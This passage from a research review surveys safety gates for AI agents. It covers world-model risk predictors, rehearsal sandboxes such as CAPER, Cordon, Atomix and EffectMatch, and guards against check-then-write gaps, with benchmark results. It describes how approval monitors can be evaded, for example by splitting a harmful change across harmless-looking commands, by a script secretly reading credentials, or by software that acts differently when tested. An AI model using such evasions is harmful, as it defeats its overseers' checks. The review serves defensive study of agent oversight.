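Small differences in this table may be due to chance. In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and used other models as predictors, measuring a new baseline each time. Without prediction, the same agent scored 76.81, 78.79 and 77.40 on safety, a spread of about two points. Gemini's gain of 2.69 points from the gate is therefore weak evidence that the gate helps. In the same test, advice from the other two predictors lowered Qwen's safety score by about five or six points, and a gate raised it by about three or four.

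The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan or pouring water near a power strip. The main measure here is the share of attempts that finished the task and passed the safety checks. The gate raised this share from 20.38% to 32.98% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28.29% to 21.15% for GLM and slightly for the other two agents. The result for GPT-5.6-Terra depends on the measure, because the benchmark couldn't evaluate the safety of some attempts. With those attempts excluded, the gate raised Terra's share from 29.44% to 31.62%.

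The gate also increased the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) used per task. On HarnessAudit, the average rose 6.31-fold, from about 135,000 to about 850,000, and on the household tasks it rose 3.15-fold. A company could avoid most of this increase by checking only actions that are hard to undo, if these are as rare as Anthropic's sample suggests. But that would probably miss the kind of delayed harm that SafePred was built to catch, such as the harm from the Python upgrade, which looked routine when the agent proposed it.

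### Accuracy and missed harm

A gate can stop only the harm that its model predicts, so the share of harmful actions the model detects matters more than the share of all actions it labels correctly. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and the model flags 10 of the harmful ones with no false alarms. It has labeled 99% of the actions correctly but missed half of the harmful ones.

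- Accuracy is the share of all actions that it labels correctly: (10 + 980) / 1,000 = 99%.
- Precision is the share of its warnings that are right: 10 / 10 = 100%.
- Recall is the share of harmful actions that it flags: 10 / 20 = 50%.

If 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a predictor that misses 10 of them and raises no false alarms is 99% accurate. A program that labels every action safe would be 98% accurate and detect none of the harmful ones. A more cautious predictor that flags 18 of the harmful actions and 40 safe ones is 95.8% accurate, and only 31% of its warnings are right, but its recall is 90%. The cautious predictor is better if a false alarm takes a manager a minute to check and a missed harmful action costs thousands of euros.

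SafePred labeled individual steps on WASP as safe or unsafe with 90.6% accuracy, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. Chen and colleagues don't report recall for this test, so the results don't show what share of the unsafe steps it missed.

Zhao and colleagues measured recall for seven prediction models, using recorded runs from both environments. Each model saw the history up to a certain action and predicted whether that action, or one up to five actions later, would break a rule. In the household tasks, the models predicted at most two actions ahead. Several models missed many risky actions even though their accuracy was fairly high. Recall tended to fall as the models predicted further ahead, although not at every step or for every model.

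Distant forecasts are harder partly because the predictor has to guess the agent's later actions as well as their consequences. If the agent has already specified an exact refund, the predictor doesn't have to guess the action, so the poor long-range results apply more to long plans than to a single proposed payment.

Results also depended on whether predictors received the full rules for the task, rules extracted from different tasks, or only general safety guidance. Full rules could improve recall. When predictors lacked them, high accuracy with weak recall was especially common on the household tasks. In the refund example, a predictor given only the rule that "refunds should be reasonable" cannot identify the manager's €200 limit.

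A predictor can also correctly warn that an action breaks a rule but name the wrong rule. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked whether the predictor named at least one of the rules that the action broke. This score, too, often fell for later actions. If the predictor warns about the customer's privacy when the actual problem is the refund limit, the agent may remove her name and still send the €180 refund.

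### What happens when the prediction is corrupted

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of a prediction by keeping the gate and altering the messages it sent back. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, damaged its key words, or reversed the forecast so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones appeared risky. In a separate condition, they replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit.

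| What the gate used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal predictions | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Unrelated text as the explanation | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Results from the sandbox | 84.71 | 78.30 |

The agent was safer with an irrelevant explanation than with a real one, although it finished less of its work. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains need not come from faithful use of the prediction. But among the altered conditions, only the reversal changed the predictor's judgment of "risky" or "safe". In the others, the gate could presumably still block the right actions even when the explanation was useless. The result shows that the explanation did little for safety, but not that the prediction did nothing.

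Most actions are safe, so reversing the predictions blocked most of them and gave the highest safety score in the table. With Gemini, the agent scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.70 for completion. A safety score therefore means little without the completion score.

In the sandbox condition, the gate receives the action's actual result from the copy, which tests whether better information would solve the problem. For Qwen and GLM, safety was almost the same as with ordinary predictions. For Gemini, safety adherence rose from 72.20 to 82.38, and completion rose slightly. Violations remained with all three models, partly because the sandbox tests one action at a time against the available checks, and an action that passes can still be part of a sequence that breaks a rule.

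In some recorded runs, an accurate or plausible forecast fails to help. In one, an agent sensibly consulted the world model before submitting a compliance report, because the filing was irreversible. The forecast of zero risk only made the agent more confident in what it had already prepared. It took the forecast as clearance and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

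In another run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's limit of 0.7, although the strip was still live and the danger had not changed. The gate let the agent pour, and the safety check failed. A fixed condition such as "the strip is off" would have blocked both attempts.

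### Agents with an exact simulator

Agents also make poor use of good forecasts, so poor forecasts explain only part of the problem. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a nearly ideal simulator to nine models that process images and text. In four tasks, including crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and moving objects with a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try a move in the copy and see the result before deciding what to do in the real task.

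Agents differed widely in how often they used the simulator. Llama-4-Maverick ran at least one simulation in 99.6% of its attempts, GPT-5 in 20.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 6.6%. In a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it. When the models had access to the simulator, the average success rate over the four tasks fell for six of the nine, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. Qian and colleagues ran each case once, so a change of a few points may be due to chance.

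They estimate that agents misused about 15% of the simulated outcomes. Some agents kept replanning after each simulation without making progress. On the image questions, agents tended to ask the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. If the guess was wrong, the simulator could return a plausible picture of the wrong answer, and the agent became more certain of it. GPT-4o assigned most of these causes, and its main label matched the human one in about 82% of the 60 cases the researchers checked.

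Qian and colleagues also instructed the agents to simulate before every real action. The average success rate then fell for all nine models, from 47% to 38% for GPT-5 and from 27% to 4% for GPT-4o-mini. Part of this decline probably comes from the test's design, which limited each attempt to 15 turns and counted each simulation as a turn. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in attempts that lasted 14.4 turns on average, which left it little chance to reach the goal. A payment system could set a separate limit for rehearsals, so this result is weaker evidence against compulsory dry runs than it appears.

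Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also often acted without requesting a prediction. In the advice setting of Zhao and colleagues, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs on HarnessAudit and in at most 16% on the household tasks, where GPT-5.6-Terra never did. On HarnessAudit, agents usually changed their next action after a consultation, but the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became a safe one was only 0% to 20%.

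These results favor having a program, rather than the agent, decide when to run a prediction and what happens as a result. An agent may skip the prediction if it is optional, and may not know how to use the result even when required to run one.

### A planner that can decline to act

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, studied such a program. The motivating example is an agent that changes the structure of a database and silently removes a rule that other services depend on, so the harm appears only a step or two later. The planner works as follows:

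1. It starts with a list of candidate actions and uses a world model to simulate each one for three steps, with the action in the first step and no further action after that.
2. It discards any candidate that is predicted to break a safety condition at any of the three steps.
3. If no candidates remain, it defers, which means that it takes no action and leaves the decision to someone else.
4. Otherwise, it picks the remaining candidate with the best predicted result for the goal.

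For the refund, the candidates might be €180 to the card, €180 as a travel voucher, or €120 to the card. If the planner predicts that all three would exceed the manager's limit, it refers the decision to her. SafePred instead prompts the agent to try again.

Madapathi tested the planner without any language model, on seven artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables. In each, some variables affect others at the next step, and an action sets one or two variables to chosen values. Madapathi built the systems, and so knew the true consequence of every action. In a quarter of the 300 test cases for each system, no candidate was safe, so deferring was the right decision.

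The main question was whether a world model predicts better with a causal structure. The structured model learns a separate rule for each variable and a map of which variables affect which. When an action sets a variable, the model replaces that variable's rule with the chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged. The unstructured models treat the action as one more input to a general prediction.

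Madapathi compared the planners by their excess violations:

> (v − v_oracle) / (v_none − v_oracle)

Here v is the planner's rate of unsafe choices, v_oracle is its rate with an oracle, a simulator that uses the true rules, and v_none is its rate with a model that predicts no change. A score of 0 means the planner did as well as it did with the oracle, and 1 means the simulation brought no benefit. In one 10-variable system, the rates were 15.3%, 11.0% and 31.7%, which gives (15.3 − 11.0) / (31.7 − 11.0), or about 0.21. The planner made unsafe choices even with the oracle, because the oracle started from imperfect measurements and could not predict random disturbances.

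| Test | Causal model | Best unstructured model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the first row is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The causal model's advantage was clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which none of the models had seen in training. A model with separate rules can combine what it has learned about each variable, while a general model has to extrapolate.

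The causal structure helped only when the model used the variables that the actions and safety conditions referred to. When the model had to invent its own hidden variables, its excess violations rose to 0.68 on the 10-variable systems, higher than for every unstructured model. The unstructured models also improved when the planner specified exactly which variable an action sets. For the refund, this suggests giving the simulator the refund total, the account balance and the bank's fee as explicit quantities, because causal structure won't reveal a fee that isn't among the variables.

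Madapathi has withdrawn an earlier version's claim of a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. The model in that version had learned a causal map with no links. The test also required a model to predict only that a variable set to a given value would take that value. The values were outside the training range, and the competing model failed mainly because it couldn't extrapolate to them. The case shows that a safety method can score well on a benchmark for reasons other than predicting consequences.

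### From benchmarks to live systems

Benchmarks give the predictor's designers a list of rules and a way to check whether an action broke one, but a live payment system has undocumented fees and customers who have already recovered their money elsewhere. The artificial systems in Madapathi's tests were especially favorable because the model could observe every relevant variable. Good results there can't show how a predictor would perform when its input lacks an important fact.

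Dangerous situations are also far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary work, so benchmarks understate the problem of false alarms. Suppose a live agent takes one harmful action in every 1,000, and a gate wrongly flags 4.5% of safe actions, as SafePred did on WASP. The gate would block about 45 safe actions for every harmful one, even if it caught every harmful action. A manager who has to review all 46 may start approving them without reading them.

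Nor do these scores measure the check-use gap, so the payment service would still need a commit guard, however good the forecast was.

A company could test a predictor on its own case by running it alongside the live system, without letting it block anything, and comparing its forecasts with what happened. This would show the false alarm rate fairly quickly. Recall would take much longer to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and the logs include only the harm that someone noticed.

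## Experiments in which the action first runs in an isolated copy

A model that predicts what a command will do can use only the command's text and the surrounding files. A runtime can instead run the command in an isolated copy, look at what changed, and then keep or discard the copy. The runtime can then observe the command's effects rather than predict them, but only on what the copy contains.

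### Snapshots, copy-on-write and staged effects

A snapshot records a system's state at one moment so the system can return to it later. Duplicating every file for each snapshot would be slow, so many storage systems use copy-on-write. At first, the snapshot and the working version share stored data. When a program changes part of the data, the storage system copies only that part, and the snapshot keeps the original. If a command changes a 2 MB file in a 10 GB workspace, the two versions together need little more than 10 GB.

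Some prototypes do not use copy-on-write. Cordon, which keeps an agent's file changes in a private view, copies the working files before it runs a command, so its startup time grows with the size of the workspace.

A snapshot can't include a bank or a customer's inbox, so a runtime stages requests to them by saving each one and sending it only after approval. A staged refund, for example, is a saved message to the bank with an amount, a destination and an identifier.

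### CAPER, step by step

The text of a terminal command often hides its effect. "make clean && make" normally deletes old build files and compiles a program again, but what it deletes depends on a separate file of instructions. In one workspace it may remove only the build files, and in another the source code and its whole history. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built CAPER so that an approver can see which of these happened before the result counts. CAPER handles each command as follows:

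1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the task's files and programs.
2. It runs the command in the container with networking off and records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start a process or make a connection.
3. It holds back the command's output, so the agent can't act on it yet.
4. It reduces the recording to a short effects report. The report lists changed files, with the changed lines for small text files, as well as attempted connections, output, and any reads of files that hold passwords or keys. It also states how many events it left out.
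5. A separate language model, the approver, receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
6. If the answer is "allow", CAPER deletes the snapshot, keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the answer is "block", CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try a safer way.

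In one recorded case, an agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's software dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside addresses. The approver blocked it. The full recording was 165 KB, and the report was 3.4 KB.

An approved command runs only once, because the system keeps the changes made in the rehearsal. Unlike in a typical dry run, the approver therefore reviews the same changes that take effect. As long as nothing else writes to the container, its files also stay the same between the check and the commit.

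### How well CAPER worked

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary programming request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or lost data. For the other, YoloFS-Ext, they hid the harm inside a tool the user asks the agent to run. The tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake.

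The evaluation compared CAPER with running the agent without approval and with six existing systems: a rule-based checker, three models that classify text as safe or unsafe, Claude Code's automatic permission mode, and YoloFS. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. The table gives percentages of tasks, and every system in it used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

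| System | SABER: harmed | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| CAPER | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

CAPER had the lowest rate of harm in the table on both benchmarks. On SABER, however, the agent safely completed fewer tasks than it did without approval. The total number of safe outcomes stayed about the same because the agent declined or paused in 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%. CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of SABER tasks, but SABER has no safe twins, so we can't tell how many of those blocks were unnecessary.

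The results on YoloFS-Ext are more striking, but the benchmark suits CAPER because the hidden harm is always a deleted or overwritten file, which the effects report shows directly. The 102 tasks are also variations on only 13 projects. The comparison with Claude Code needs care too, because Wu and colleagues ran its permission classifier on an OpenAI model. They also corrected SABER's scoring program after finding that it counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original scoring, CAPER's harm rate was 9.0%, still well below the 16.0% for Claude Code's automatic mode.

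The YoloFS results show why someone other than the agent has to decide whether to accept an action's result before it takes effect. Of the 36 dangerous runs in which the agent never undid anything, 33 ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than having no approval step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to credentials that the agent had already sent and couldn't take back.

Another test compared observation with prediction. The approver was the same each time, but it received different evidence about the tasks in YoloFS-Ext.

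| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in the container | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented at least as much harm as running it in the copy and observing them, though the difference was only four tasks and may be chance. But the predictions left the approver so unsure that it also blocked most of the safe twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program that the predictor couldn't read. Running the commands helped mainly by allowing the approver to let harmless ones through.

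Good evidence didn't make up for a weak approver. When a less capable model reviewed the effects observed in the isolated copy, false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report apparently made that model less cautious.

The isolation itself added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The average cost per SABER task was $0.019, compared with $0.006 for the agent alone, and most of the increase came from the approver's model calls.

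### Cordon's single decision for a whole task

CAPER checks one command at a time, so an attacker could get a harmful change through by splitting it across several commands that each look harmless. Chen and colleagues designed Cordon to hold back all of a task's effects and check them together.

The main example for Cordon is an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records which earlier results went into each new one, so it can trace the pending message back to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact characters. It then checks the file changes, pending messages and permissions together. If they pass, it moves the files into the real workspace and releases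 the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which included hidden writes to sensitive files and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Programs modeled on existing defenses stopped 14, detected 5 only afterward and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built these workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon looks for, so the result is little evidence of how well it would stop unfamiliar harms. Since every workflow was risky, the test also couldn't measure false alarms. On selected tasks from two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% in both cases on the other).

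When all of Cordon's approval requests were granted, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Without the wait for approvals, workflows under Cordon were about a quarter faster than unprotected ones, because the system ended some unsafe runs early. A company whose agents rarely do anything unsafe shouldn't expect that speedup. Cordon's bookkeeping took up 22% to 23% of the running time, which is a better guide to how much it slows ordinary work.

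Cordon undid failed steps by discarding the private copy. In 15 trials, this took a median of 4 milliseconds, left no stray changes, and allowed the task to continue every time. The restore and reset commands in Git, the tool most programmers use to track file versions, left a median of 73 differences because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking. Adding a cleanup command removed those files, but three trials still failed because Git hadn't restored the file permissions.

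### Atomix and work that has yet to arrive

Cordon checks whether a task's effects are acceptable together. Atomix, which holds back the confirmation email in the travel example, handles timing when several agents share the same records. A version guard can show that nobody has changed booking 310 so far, but not whether an agent that started earlier is about to change it. That matters if the next step is to send an email, which can't be unsent.

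Mohammadi and colleagues give each piece of work a number that fixes its place in the order. Atomix records every resource that a transaction reads or changes, and then seals the transaction so that it can't add more. For each resource r, the program that coordinates the agents maintains a frontier, a number that rises only when all earlier work on that resource has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only if

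> frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed

Suppose one agent's €60 refund on booking 310 is number 4 and another agent's €180 refund is number 5. The second refund must wait until the first goes through or fails. If the first goes through, the refund total that the second agent read is out of date, so Atomix aborts the second agent's transaction and restarts it from the new total. A refund on booking 311 doesn't have to wait for either.

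The rule covers only work that the coordinating program tracks, so it would miss a refund that a clerk types directly into the booking system. The frontier is also unrelated to permission, but Mohammadi and colleagues allow a further check just before commit, which a company could use to test authority.

Atomix handles an action according to how far the system can delay or undo it:

| Kind of effect | When the agent asks for it | At commit | If the transaction aborts |
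|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable, such as a local file write | Atomix saves the change and tells the agent that it is staged | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible, such as a refundable hotel booking | Atomix carries it out immediately | It becomes final | Atomix compensates for it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

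Only bufferable effects stay in something like a private copy, since a hotel sees a reversible booking immediately.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested each method on 500 emails that should not be sent because the work behind them had failed. Atomix sent none, while a system that relied on compensation sent 400 and one that restored a saved state and retried sent 200. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails.

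Atomix had less of an advantage in other tests. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in a customer service benchmark, agents using Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly. Agents that restored a saved state completed 53%, which is no real difference, and agents using the remaining methods completed at most 7%. In a test that combined faults, competing agents and irreversible messages, three other methods came within five percentage points of Atomix. Agents waited about 96 milliseconds on average with one of those methods, compared with 0.1 milliseconds with Atomix.

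These results depend on people describing each tool correctly. When the researchers classified the email wrongly, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid messages. When they declared too few of the resources a tool uses, Atomix allowed 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Declaring too many was safe but made agents wait for each other unnecessarily.

### Comparing the collected changes with the approved ones

An approver in CAPER must judge whether the observed changes suit the request. If someone has already stated exactly which changes are acceptable, a program can compare the observed changes with those. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule the Effect Commit Contract and its implementation EffectMatch.

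In the paper's example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database also contains a trigger, a small program that runs automatically after certain changes, which adds a notification that nobody approved. The agent's command is exactly the approved one, and the database reports success.

EffectMatch runs the command inside a database transaction but doesn't commit it yet. It collects every change, including those that triggers made, and compares the collected set E with the approved set A. There are three possible results:

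- Exact: the collection is complete and E = A.
- Diverged: the collection is complete and E ≠ A.
- Indeterminate: EffectMatch can't establish that it has collected everything.

EffectMatch commits only an exact match. Here E contains an extra notification, so EffectMatch rolls back both changes and saves a record that prevents later steps from treating the invoice as paid. As in CAPER, any changes it commits are the same ones it checked. The approval is valid for only one attempt.

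To ensure that the collection is complete, EffectMatch first checks that it can observe or block every route by which the command could cause a lasting effect. It does not run the command if it finds a route it doesn't recognize, so an engineer has to register the tables, triggers and functions in advance.

Zhang and colleagues introduced errors, such as missing, duplicate or altered changes, into tasks that otherwise ended correctly. They ran every case three times.

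| Tasks | Source of the approved result | Correct results saved by EffectMatch | Wrong results saved without it | Wrong results saved by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | Written independently | 9 of 9 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 business tasks | Written independently | 36 of 36 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks | Saved from an error-free run | 618 of 618 | 492 | 0 |

The test in the last row is the largest, but it gives the weakest evidence because the program already had the right answer from an earlier run, which a company wouldn't have for a new task. The tests in the first two rows are more realistic because the researchers worked out the approved result from the request, the starting data and the business rules. They did this for only 15 tasks, and working out the approved result may be hard when a request leaves the agent a choice.

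Comparing results also avoided some needless rejections. A simpler program that discarded the work after any tool error blocked 21 correct results among the 618, even though the agent had recovered from the error. EffectMatch accepted all 21.

Zhang and colleagues also show why reading the request more closely can't solve the problem. They made 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. An approver that allows the clean case must also allow the matching case with the hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 of the clean cases, so it could prevent only 30 of the hidden effects. A check of the actual changes distinguished the two cases in all 38 pairs.

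The added time was about 1 millisecond for a typical business task in a local simulator. Checking the routes out of a PostgreSQL database raised the median time for one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

When a payment goes through an outside company, EffectMatch can control the request but can't inspect the result before it takes effect. In the refund example, the approved set might include a €180 drop in the agency's account. If the bank takes €205 instead, EffectMatch could classify the result as diverged, provided it can read the account afterward. It would then stop any later steps that depend on the refund, but the bank would already have taken its fee.

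### Where the copy misleads

A copy lacks any changes made to the live records after the runtime created it. If a clerk issues a refund in the meantime, replacing the live records with the copy would erase the refund. Atomix deals with this by starting again when a record has changed. EffectMatch instead locks the tables from its first read until the commit, which would be impractical during a long wait for approval.

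The copy may also lack files that the command needs. To save time, Cordon's snapshots leave out the folders that hold a project's version history and some of its installed packages, so a command that depends on these folders could behave differently there.

Turning off the network changes what many programs do. An installer that can't download a package fails, and in CAPER that failure is the actual result, because the command won't run again. A command meant to contact another service, such as one that publishes code, can't do its job in the isolated copy. Someone has to allow a second run with the network on, which reopens the check-use gap. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. This shows what the command tried to send, but everything the command does next depends on the placeholder.

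Payments and messages have the same problem. An agent can prepare a refund in the copy, but it can't learn whether the bank will reject the card, add a fee or take two days. If the next step needs the bank's confirmation number, the rehearsal has to stop there or continue with a made-up one. Held messages can also fail separately. If Atomix sends the first of two emails and the second fails, it can't take back the first.

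A call during a rehearsal can disclose information. Suppose an agent compares three hotels by sending each one the customer's name and travel dates. It may book only one room, or none, but all three hotels now know about the trip. Such a call can look harmless because it only requests a price and changes no records. Restoring a snapshot removes the hotels' answers from the agent's workspace, but the hotels still have the customer's details. CAPER avoids this disclosure by blocking all connections. Wu and colleagues say that a runtime could allow downloads from approved sites, since a rollback would remove whatever arrived, but the outgoing request could still contain private data.

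In the CAPER experiments, the approver was a model that the researchers reached through an outside service. The approver reads the conversation and the effects report. CAPER never copies the value of a detected credential into the report, but the report can include changed lines from ordinary files. A company that uses an outside model this way shares that material before anyone has approved the command.

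Software may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and neither of CAPER's benchmarks includes a program that does.

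## Experiments on checking again at commit time

The agent's software or the service has to check again before the write to catch changes to the live record since the rehearsal. Experiments show that the result depends on where this second check happens and which facts it covers.

### Shortening the gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, to measure how common check-use gaps are in ordinary agent tasks. They started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools, and kept the 66 that suited the question and needed at least two tool calls. They labeled a task vulnerable if one call reads something and a later call relies on it not having changed. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book it. By this definition, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

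They tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rewords the user's request so that the agent checks again just before acting, or acts in a single step. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the calls.** A program compares the agent's tool calls with a list of risky pairs and stops the agent when it finds one. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% of those that the agent produced.
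- **Fusing two calls.** One combined tool replaces a risky pair, so the model doesn't stop to reason between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The starting figure is surprisingly low for an agent that made 55 vulnerable plans, probably because the monitor, which misses about six of every seven vulnerable sequences, counted them in this test. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the defences work.

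The gap itself became about 95% shorter, which is a clearer result. The fused call that Lilienthal and Hong describe as atomic is atomic only in that the model can't pause in the middle. Another user's change can still arrive during the remaining 0.07 seconds.

### Harmful changes paired with harmless ones

A service that tests a condition during the write can close the gap between check and write, but may also block actions that are still correct. Zheng and colleagues built ShiftGuard to measure both effects. It covers 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. For each operation, it pairs changes that make the action unsafe with similar changes that leave it safe.

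One operation promotes a data snapshot, making a saved version of a dataset the official one. When the agent reads the record, the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows the promotion, and the record is at version 17. The table shows how three guards respond if something changes before the write.

| Change before the write | Global-epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
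|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and the record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit updates the record, which moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global-epoch guard uses one counter for the whole system and blocks the commit if anything has changed. The version guard checks only the snapshot's record. The predicate guard checks whether the snapshot is still valid, intact, unpromoted and permitted by policy, so it blocks the commit only in the first case.

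Zheng and colleagues implemented the operations on a PostgreSQL database and timed each change to fall between the check and the write. Each method handled 3,520 scripted decisions: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with no change.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
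| Check, then write in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global-epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard, with the number recorded by the runtime | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

All three guards prevented every unsafe write, so the differences in safe completion come from how often they blocked harmless changes. The version guard's 80% follows from the test's design, in which 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the record, and would be different for a company with different traffic.

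The safe-completion scores are also higher than the agent's own success rate because Zheng and colleagues count a trial as a safe completion if the record ends in the right state, even if another program put it there. In 700 of the harmful-change trials, the guard blocked the agent but the final state was still right. Without those trials, the three scores would be about 9%, 18% and 55%, in the same order.

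In this test, a separate check was no better than no check because the harmful change always arrived just after the check. In another test, up to 16 programs changed records at random times while agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds before acting. Unguarded writes were unsafe in up to 66.0% of attempts, compared with up to 0.2% for writes with a separate last-moment check. Such a check therefore removes most accidental conflicts when it takes a fraction of a millisecond. It gives much less protection if it is slow or if someone can choose when to make the change.

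When records were busy in the same test, with 16 programs making changes and 70% of those changes harmless, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the global-epoch guard 3.5%. The guards took well under a millisecond to run, so the main drawback of a crude guard is the work it blocks.

A transaction that locked the record during its check and write also allowed no unsafe writes. In the forced test, it reached 89.8% safe completion, a higher rate than the predicate guard. However, the lock delayed the harmful change until after the agent's write, which made the test easier. When changes arrived at random, the two methods performed similarly.

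### Who supplies the version number

A version guard's reliability depends on the version number it compares with the current one. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this matters using 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models, which had to include the version number in their requests.

For the same proposals, the guard let unsafe writes through on 4.9% of decisions when it used the model's number and on none when it used the number the runtime had recorded during the read.

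The failures occurred when models wrote the wrong version number. If a model writes 18 when the snapshot is at version 17, a failed validation can move the record to 18, and the guard then allows the promotion because the numbers match. If the record stays at 17, the model's mistake blocks a safe action.

The unsafe rate depended on how accurately each model copied the number. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied it correctly, and their unsafe rates were at most 1.1%. Llama-3.2-3B, tested separately, had unsafe rates of 14.8% in one set of proposals and 31.7% in another.

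These models are small, and a stronger one would probably copy a number more reliably. But the runtime already has the right number, so there is no reason to rely on a model to copy it.

### Conditions that nobody declared

The predicate guard did well partly because the main tests used the same conditions that the researchers had written into it. They also tested five hazards outside those conditions, with 20 trials each, and the guard let the hazard through every time.

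| Hazard that appears after the agent's read | Does it change the target record? | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approval for a role expires | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| Another rotation of the same credential starts | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| A new job starts to depend on a file that the agent is about to delete | No | Allows | Allows |
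| The shared quota for extra workers runs out | No | Allows | Allows |

The version guard stopped the first three hazards because it reacts to any change in the record, including changes its designers never considered. It missed the other two because the relevant facts were in other tables. The global-epoch guard missed them too, because its counter didn't cover those tables in this test.

A company could run both guards, but together they would still block every harmless change that the version guard blocks. It could instead add the missing conditions to the predicate, which is simple for facts in the same record and harder for facts elsewhere.

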